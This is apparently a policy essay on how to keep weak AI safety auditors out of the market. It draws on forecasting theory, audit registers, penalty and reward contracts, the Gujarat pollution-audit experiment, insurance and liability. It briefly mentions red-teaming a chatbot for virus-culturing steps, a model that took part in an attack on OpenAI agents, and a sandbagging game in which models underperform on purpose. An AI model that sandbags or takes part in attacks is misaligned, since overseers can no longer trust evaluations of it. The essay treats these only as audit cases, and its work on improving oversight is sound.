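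The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and Nature, which chooses the events. If the forecaster knew how Nature was choosing, they could pass by announcing the true probabilities, because the test doesn't fail forecasters who do that. The minimax theorem, a standard result in game theory, then implies that the forecaster can do almost as well without knowing, by randomising between forecasts in the right way.

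*Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019) gives an example of a test that a forecaster can almost always pass without knowing anything about the events. Suppose an auditor must predict ten yes-or-no events by assigning a probability to each of the 1,024 possible sequences of outcomes. The auditor passes if the sequence that occurs had a higher probability in its forecast than in a benchmark forecast. An ignorant auditor can copy the benchmark, pick one sequence at random, declare it impossible and spread its probability over the others. Every other sequence then has a slightly higher probability than in the benchmark, so the auditor has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of failing.

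Few weak auditors are likely to cheat this way, since most probably believe they are good. But an accreditor that required only "well-calibrated forecasts" would accept an auditor that knew nothing beyond the base rate.

### Tests that ignorance can't beat

Sandroni's theorem assumes that the tester is open to any account of how events arise. Pomatto shows that if the tester can rule out enough accounts in advance, a test may exist that true experts pass and ignorant forecasters can't be sure of passing.

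Planted-flaw tests avoid the problem more directly, because the tester controls which models are flawed. Suppose the tester tosses a coin for each of ten models to decide whether to plant a flaw, and the pass mark is eight correct answers. An auditor who can't detect the flaws has a 5.5% chance of passing, and randomising their answers won't improve those odds. The test fails a person who truthfully says that each model has a 50% chance of being flawed. Sandroni's theorem doesn't cover tests that fail such people, but buyers of audits want them to fail because they can't tell which models are flawed.

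Comparing auditors on the same systems also helps. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart 2008) looks at the occasions when one expert says 40% and another says 30%. The events can't happen both 40% and 30% of the time on those occasions, so if the disagreement keeps recurring, at least one expert will fail the test. A true expert passes this test whatever the others do. A false expert tested beside a true one fails in all but a "small" set of cases.

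"Small" has a technical meaning here, and the exceptions may be ordinary. If two weak auditors both give every system a 10% chance of being flawed, and 10% turn out to be flawed, they never disagree and both pass. The comparison therefore needs at least one auditor who knows more than the base rate. The experts in the model also announce their forecasts simultaneously, and auditors should too, so that weak auditors can't copy strong ones.

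Other ways around the problem are less practical. Olszewski and Sandroni's *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) constructs a test that rarely fails a true expert and that an ignorant one can't game. But as Pomatto explains, such tests may never produce a verdict on some sequences of events, and a hospital has to decide this year. Shmaya proved that ignorant experts can game practically any test of a single expert who forecasts one period at a time, which is how an auditor would normally forecast.

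A buyer may not need to determine whether an auditor is a true expert. In *The principal-agent approach to testing experts*, Olszewski and Peski study a client who knows what they would do without advice. The client keeps an adviser for a trial period, then dismisses them if following the advice has led to worse results on average than ignoring it would have. If both sides are patient enough, a client with a true expert gets nearly the full value of the expertise, and a client with a false one loses very little. The method requires the client to see how each decision turned out. A hospital can therefore use it to test an auditor's predictions about everyday errors, but not predictions about a disaster that may happen only once.

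### Registering every audit

Even a good scoring system fails if auditors choose which results to submit. If a weak auditor could take the three-flaw test 20 times in secret, it would have a 43% chance of passing at least once and could then advertise that result.

The remedy is a public register where auditors record each audit before starting it. Fathom suggests clinical trials as a model because their registries and common protocols let others compare results. Each entry would give the date, the developer, the version of the system, the scope and the people doing the work. The auditor would later add the outcome, or record that the developer had ended the audit or refused to allow publication. A customer who saw three registered audits but only one report would at least know to ask about the other two, which would make audit shopping harder.

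The register should come with a rule against each of the known ways to inflate a record, including the methods that investment consultants used.

| Way to inflate a record | Rule against it |
|---|---|
| Leaving out failures and former clients | Count every registered audit, including those that ended early |
| Adding old successes to the record later | Score only forecasts that the auditor filed before the outcome |
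| Choosing an easy comparison | Compare auditors with one another, and with a cheap automated auditor, on the same systems |
| Advertising the best of several teams or methods | Combine the results of all teams under the same owner |
| Retaking a test until luck intervenes | Limit the attempts and publish all of them |
| Making vague predictions | Name in advance who will decide the outcome, and how |
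| Answering "inconclusive" to avoid mistakes | Count it as a miss if the flaw is present |
| Trading on the work of people who have left | List the staff behind each result and retest after major departures |
| Closing a bad firm and opening a new one | Attach the record to the senior staff as well as the firm |

If records follow individuals, able auditors may avoid difficult clients or refuse to hire promising beginners. Requiring every auditor to forecast the same claims leaves them less time to search for new dangers. A sensible register would label exploratory work as such and publish it without a score.

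Developers will object that the register reveals their plans, since an entry in March may disclose a model they intend to announce in May. The auditor can first publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the entry, a short code that hides the text but later lets readers check that nobody altered it. The auditor can then publish the full entry after the release. Forecasts about dangerous flaws can be sealed the same way until the developer has fixed the flaws.

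Auditors may resist publicity too. Under ISO's rules, a provider must keep the identity of participating laboratories confidential unless they or the customer waive this. Confidentiality encourages laboratories to take part and learn from their mistakes, but it also prevents a hospital from looking up which laboratory did badly. If an AI scheme copied this rule, each auditor would learn how good it was, but buyers would know no more than before. Auditors should therefore have to waive confidentiality before they take the test, when they don't yet know their results.

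## Payment, assignment and liability rules that keep weak auditors out

A buyer who can't identify the strong auditors can still offer terms that only strong auditors would accept. Careful auditors have reason to want such terms. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a working auditor argues that a credible market protects auditors who do the job properly from being undercut by those who don't.

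### Contracts that weak auditors would decline

If half of the missed flaws in the worked example eventually surface, later events contradict 1% of the strong auditor's audits and 4.5% of the weak one's. Suppose the buyer pays a fee *F*, and the auditor pays a penalty *P* whenever a missed flaw surfaces. In millions of dollars, the strong auditor covers its costs if

*F* − 0.01*P* ≥ 1.0

and the weak auditor loses money if

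*F* − 0.045*P* < 0.1

Both conditions can hold only if 0.035*P* is more than 0.9, so the penalty must be above $25.7m. The fee must then be about $1.26m, which is the strong auditor's cost plus the $0.26m it expects to pay in penalties.

The buyer could instead pay a reward *R* for each confirmed flaw and charge auditors *E* to take part. The conditions become 0.08*R* − *E* ≥ 1.0 for the strong auditor and 0.01*R* − *E* < 0.1 for the weak one. The reward must be above 0.9/0.07, or about $12.9m, and the entry charge about $29,000. Without the charge, a weak auditor would make an average profit of about $29,000 per audit from the flaws it occasionally finds.

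| $m per audit | Penalty contract, strong | Penalty contract, weak | Reward contract, strong | Reward contract, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee or entry charge | 1.257 | 1.257 | −0.029 | −0.029 |
| Average penalty or reward | −0.257 | −1.157 | 1.029 | 0.129 |
| Cost of the audit | −1.000 | −0.100 | −1.000 | −0.100 |
| Profit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At these figures both auditors break even, so the buyer has to raise both the penalty and the fee slightly. A penalty of $27m and a fee of $1.29m would give the strong auditor a profit of $20,000 per audit and the weak one a loss of $25,000. The buyer would pay just over $1.0m on average, net of penalties, for an audit worth $1.6m.

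The same terms discourage shirking. A strong auditor who ran only the weak auditor's tests would miss as many flaws as a weak one and lose the same $25,000.

### Why these contracts are hard to use

Few small auditors could pay a penalty of $25.7m, which is also larger than the $20m harm it is meant to prevent. A firm with $5m can lose at most $5m, however much liability it has agreed to. If every auditor had $5m, a fee of $1.05m would cover a strong auditor's costs and expected penalties, but a weak auditor would make about $0.73m per audit at that fee and go bankrupt only when it was caught.

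Buyers could demand a deposit in advance. But if each deposit had to be held for five years to give flaws time to surface, a firm doing ten audits a year would have about $1.3bn tied up. Such a rule would favour large accounting firms over small research groups, regardless of which were better at finding flaws. Auditors could insure against the penalty, but if an insurer charged them all the same premium, weak auditors would lose their reason to stay out of the market.

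The required penalty also depends on how often missed flaws are discovered. If only one in ten were, the penalty would have to be about $129m. The contract won't deter weak auditors that believe they are strong.

Both contracts also encourage false alarms. Under the penalty contract, an auditor could fail every system without testing any, collect $1.26m each time and never miss a flaw. Under the reward contract, a weak auditor that could get one bogus flaw confirmed in every hundred audits would earn an extra $0.13m per audit. To keep it out, the buyer would have to raise the reward to $15m and the entry charge to $0.2m.

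Someone therefore has to decide what counts as a serious flaw. Suppose an auditor gets a chatbot to explain most of the steps for culturing a virus, and the developer replies that the same steps are in a textbook. With $12.9m at stake, both sides would hire lawyers. The Center for Democracy and Technology finds little agreement even on the key risks, so a contract would have to define serious flaws in advance. Auditors would then have little reason to look for anything else.

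Rewards can also fail when auditing deters unsafe behaviour. In the model by Bova and colleagues, good auditors then have nothing to catch, so they stop earning bounties and give up their expensive methods, and the companies become careless again. In the worked example, if hiring a strong auditor halved the share of flawed systems, it would find 4 flaws per 100 audits and lose about $0.5m per audit under the reward contract.

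Bova and colleagues recommend paying every auditor and taking the money back if the government later finds that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour. In their model, the payment has to be only slightly larger than the extra cost of good auditing. But in that model, weak auditors' clients are usually unsafe and the government learns of every miss. In the worked example, a weak auditor would lose its $1.26m fee after only 4.5% of audits. That averages $57,000 per audit, which is far too little to deter it. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme needs a government that can monitor AI companies well, and they warn that auditors may avoid a business in which one missed flaw could ruin them.

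### Why bonuses attract unskilled fund managers

Investors have tried for decades to pay fund managers in ways that reward only skill. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) examines whether any such scheme can work when investors see a manager's returns but not how the manager earned them. Hedge funds typically charge about 2% of the money they manage each year, plus 20% of any profit above a benchmark.

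An unskilled fund manager can imitate a skilled one who beats the benchmark by 10% a year. The manager sells options that pay the buyer if an unlikely event happens, such as share prices falling below a certain level by a certain day, and puts the proceeds into the fund. The fund ends the year 10% ahead of the benchmark if the event doesn't happen and loses everything if it does.

If the options are fairly priced, the chance of surviving a year is at least 1/1.1, or about 91%. More generally, an unskilled manager can match any series of returns that multiplies investors' money by *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₜ relative to the benchmark, with a probability of at least

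1/(*x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₜ)

For ten years at 10%, that is about 39%. If a hundred unskilled managers did this independently, around 39 would have perfect ten-year records. Starting with $100m, each of them could expect to collect more than $40m in fees, compared with more than $80m for a manager with real skill. The unskilled managers don't have to be dishonest, since some may believe they have found a clever strategy.

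Postponing the bonus until the end doesn't solve the problem, because a surviving fund has grown enough to make up for the chance of collapse. Making managers invest their own money in the fund doesn't solve it either. Fairly priced options break even on average, so the manager's own stake does too, and the fees are still profit.

Penalties also fail, because any penalty that deters unskilled fund managers deters skilled ones too. Suppose each manager must put up $10m, which they lose if the fund collapses. The unskilled manager has a 61% chance of losing it over ten years, so the attempt is worthwhile only if success pays at least $15.9m in fees. The skilled manager could make $15.9m more than the benchmark by investing the same $10m privately, so a lower fee wouldn't attract them either.

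The published version, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), concludes that no payment scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones using returns alone. In *Transferable Deposits as a Screening Mechanism*, Lagziel and Lehrer (2018) reply that a different kind of deposit can, at least for a single-period investment. Under their scheme, only the best managers agree to take part.

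Much like the unskilled manager, an AI auditor who gives every system a clean report looks successful until the rare disaster. The auditor doesn't need the options, because nine systems in ten are sound anyway. Paying auditors a bonus for every year without an accident would therefore attract weak ones.

The argument against penalties applies less to auditors than to fund managers. A skilled fund manager who posts a deposit gives up unusually high returns on that money, but an auditor's skill at finding flaws doesn't raise the return on their savings. Penalties could therefore separate strong auditors from weak ones in principle, if the auditors could afford them.

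Foster and Young's preferred remedy is for managers to disclose their positions and strategies, which would reveal the options. The equivalent for an auditor is to disclose its methods and logs. That would expose an auditor that ran no tests but might not expose one that diligently ran the wrong tests.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing how auditors are paid comes from pollution control. In 1996 a court in the Indian state of Gujarat required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The factories chose and paid their own auditors, though the rules looked strict in other ways. Each four-person team needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports.

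The average price of an audit was about 24,000 rupees ($480), and some auditors reportedly sold reports for less than half of that. Doing the work properly cost an auditor around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. An honest auditor would have lost money at the usual price, and many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half under new rules:

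- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

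The researchers also sent the colleges to some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors, to check the accuracy of ordinary audits. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, while the colleges found that 59% did. In 73% of the audits, auditors reported a figure just under this limit, where it was unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings.

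The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%, but auditors still reported 39% of soot and dust readings as just under the limit, while the colleges' checks found only 14% in that range.

A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that pollution had also fallen at plants under the new rules, by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator saved its harshest punishments for them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten.

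This was a large improvement, but it came mainly from auditors changing their behaviour. Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The effect remained when Duflo and colleagues compared reports by the same firm under each system, so better auditors taking the better-paid jobs can't explain it. The auditors already knew how to measure smoke, but they reported more truthfully when the factory wasn't paying them.

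The experiment therefore provides strong evidence about moral hazard but little about selection. Two years was too short to show whether fair pay would attract better firms, although more auditors volunteered than the scheme could use. The researchers also introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They think the parts depend on one another. Without the checks, for example, a factory could bribe its assigned auditor.

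### Neutral assignment and pooled fees for AI

Some developers accept the case for such a system. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consultancy Accenture would place evaluators inside the company to attack its newest models and test its safeguards. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1bn over five years. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, but said that a shared fund or the government should pay and that neither option exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

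In the worked example, a shared fund of $200m a year could pay for 200 strong audits. It could also pay for computing. METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents relied on credits from OpenAI. According to Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, the investigators used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. With money from the fund, an auditor could use a different company's model, which might not share the same blind spots.

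The Federation of American Scientists proposes that developers who opt in pay fees to a federal clearinghouse, which would assign them accredited auditors. This would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. It would also help when customers, such as ten hospitals, each wait for another to buy an audit, because the developer would pay for the audit and spread the cost across all its customers through its prices.

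But developers with something to hide may not opt in. The plants in Gujarat had to take part, and their electricity could be cut off. Opting in would matter more if large customers or insurers accepted only audits arranged this way. Other industries offer little precedent for compulsion. Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives. After Enron, three former SEC chairmen supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it.

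Neutral assignment could also make adverse selection worse. If the clearinghouse pays $1.1m per audit in the worked example, a strong auditor makes a profit of $0.1m and a weak one makes $1.0m, and the weak one no longer has to find clients. If 50 weak auditors and five strong ones qualified, random assignment would give the strong ones about 9% of the work. The clearinghouse would therefore need to test auditors' ability before admitting them, or give more work to those who do well.

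Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests a fund run by an independent nonprofit, partly to avoid antitrust problems when competitors pool money. Assessors would need strong internal security and a demonstrated record in red-teaming. Requiring a record is sensible, but few AI auditors have one that outsiders can check, and a new group of excellent red-teamers would have none.

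#### Paying auditors to find planted flaws

A clearinghouse that pays auditors could make the earlier reward contract affordable by planting flaws. The contract needs a $12.9m reward mainly because only one system in ten has a real flaw. Suppose the clearinghouse includes an altered version of the model in every audit without telling the auditor which version is altered, and that a strong auditor finds the planted flaw 80% of the time and a weak one 10% of the time. The reward would then fall to about $1.29m, with the same $29,000 entry charge.

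An auditor would never owe more than the entry charge, so small firms could take part. The clearinghouse would also know the right answer in advance. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which an employer secretly changes something and pays the inspector according to whether the inspector reports it.

The main danger is that auditors would concentrate on planted flaws and neglect real ones. The clearinghouse would have to make the two hard to tell apart, and probably also pay auditors extra for finding real flaws. It would also need the developer's cooperation and several skilled people to plant a new flaw for each audit. Planting flaws in only 20% of audits, the rate of checks in Gujarat, would take less work, but the reward would rise to about $6.4m.

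### Insurance and certificates

Suppose an insurer in the worked example covers the full $20m loss, and developers fix whatever the auditor finds. The insurer expects to pay $0.4m in claims per system after a strong audit and $1.8m after a weak one. With the cost of the audit included, the totals are $1.4m and $1.9m, so the insurer should hire the strong auditor even if customers can't tell the two auditors apart.

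An insurer has a financial reason to reject weak auditors only if it bears most of the loss. A weak auditor saves it $0.9m per audit but misses 0.07 more flaws on average, so the saving is worth taking unless each missed flaw costs the insurer more than about $12.9m. If the policy paid no more than $1m, using the weak auditor would add at most $70,000 to expected claims.

The policy's terms therefore matter a great deal for products such as AIUC-1, the AI Underwriting Company's certificate for AI agents. Desai calls the joint product with the AICPA promising but doesn't mention who pays if a certified agent causes harm. The organisation behind the certificate has reason to insist on strong auditors if it pays large claims, but if the customer bears the loss, its main interest is in selling more certificates, as it is for any other certifier.

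If every missed flaw led to a claim, the insurer would need to see about 73 to 86 insured systems per auditor to recognise strong auditors by comparing claims. This estimate uses the earlier formula for track records. A large insurer could reach that number within a year or two.

But Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, point out that many AI products share components, especially the large models they are built on. If 80 insured chatbots run on the same model, their records are closer to one observation than to 80. A single flaw could also produce 80 claims of $20m at once, for a total of $1.6bn. Insurers would respond by capping their cover or excluding such events, and the cap could easily fall below the level at which they prefer strong auditors.

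Tomei and colleagues are nevertheless optimistic about insurance. They cite commercial building owners who replaced roofs and made other improvements after premiums rose, and insurers who charge less to companies with better cybersecurity. In both cases, insurers could use many past claims to set prices. They have no such claims for catastrophic misuse of AI, so insurance is more likely to improve audits for everyday errors than audits for rare disasters.

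### Liability and safe harbours

In the worked example, a developer liable for the full $20m has reason to hire a strong auditor for its own use. Tomei and colleagues report that some AI suppliers have voluntarily accepted this kind of liability, offering customers unlimited indemnities to keep up sales.

A safe harbour, which protects a company from legal claims if it meets certain conditions, can remove a developer's incentive to hire a strong auditor. If any clean report gave full protection, and each reported flaw cost $1m to fix, the developer could expect to spend $1.08m on the audit and repairs with a strong auditor and $0.11m with a weak one. It would choose the weak auditor and have little reason to care what that auditor missed. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

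Legislators who want to encourage audits could offer partial protection instead. The developer in the example prefers the strong auditor as long as an undetected flaw would cost it more than about $14m, so legislators could reduce its liability by up to 30%. Or they could give full protection only to developers whose auditors have passed a test of how well they find flaws.

A different kind of safe harbour protects testers who act in good faith. Researchers who attack a public chatbot without permission may break its terms of use and risk losing their accounts or being sued. Protection would let unknown but capable people show what they can find without first persuading a developer to hire them.

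Auditors could be liable too, but the usual legal test is a poor match for the penalty contract. Courts generally ask whether a professional was negligent, meaning less careful than a competent colleague would have been. A weak auditor that followed the accepted checklist would probably win such a case, even if a stronger one would have found the flaw. Strict liability, where the auditor pays however careful it was, would be closer to the contract, but it would have the same problem that some auditors can't pay. Tomei and colleagues also note that the law on harm caused by AI is still unsettled.

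### Tests that public bodies could run

Governments could avoid some of these difficulties by doing the most important tests themselves. A public institute has no fee to lose by reporting a flaw, and it doesn't have to persuade customers that it is better than cheaper rivals.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared auditing in nine settings, including aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and financial accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where risks were severe or uncertain, checking was expensive, or auditors had to see sensitive information. The paper therefore recommends that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially tests that need access to a model's internals. Private auditors, under public supervision, could examine company procedures and security and run tests that need only ordinary access.

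This division also makes sense as a response to adverse selection, because it would leave private auditors with mostly routine work, where losing the best of them does the least harm.

But the recommendation is based on what other industries do, and Stein and colleagues didn't measure whether those arrangements work well. The comparison with other industries is also weaker on pay. They put the salary of a nuclear cybersecurity analyst at about $122,000 a year, which a government can match, while an ordinary researcher at a frontier AI developer earns about $1m. They estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of staff for this work. The EU appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026, according to Stan.

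In a model by Bova and colleagues, a government regulator reduced risk more than private auditors who detected unsafe behaviour equally well, because the regulator never stopped investing in good methods. But it also slowed down companies whose products carried little risk, whereas private auditors gave up where their work had no effect. This slowdown is a reason to limit government testing to the most dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons.

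Public institutes can also miss flaws, and an institute with no competitors may not find out. The UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game showed how easily a capable team can fail. Governments could enter their own testers in the same planted-flaw tests as private auditors and publish both sets of results.
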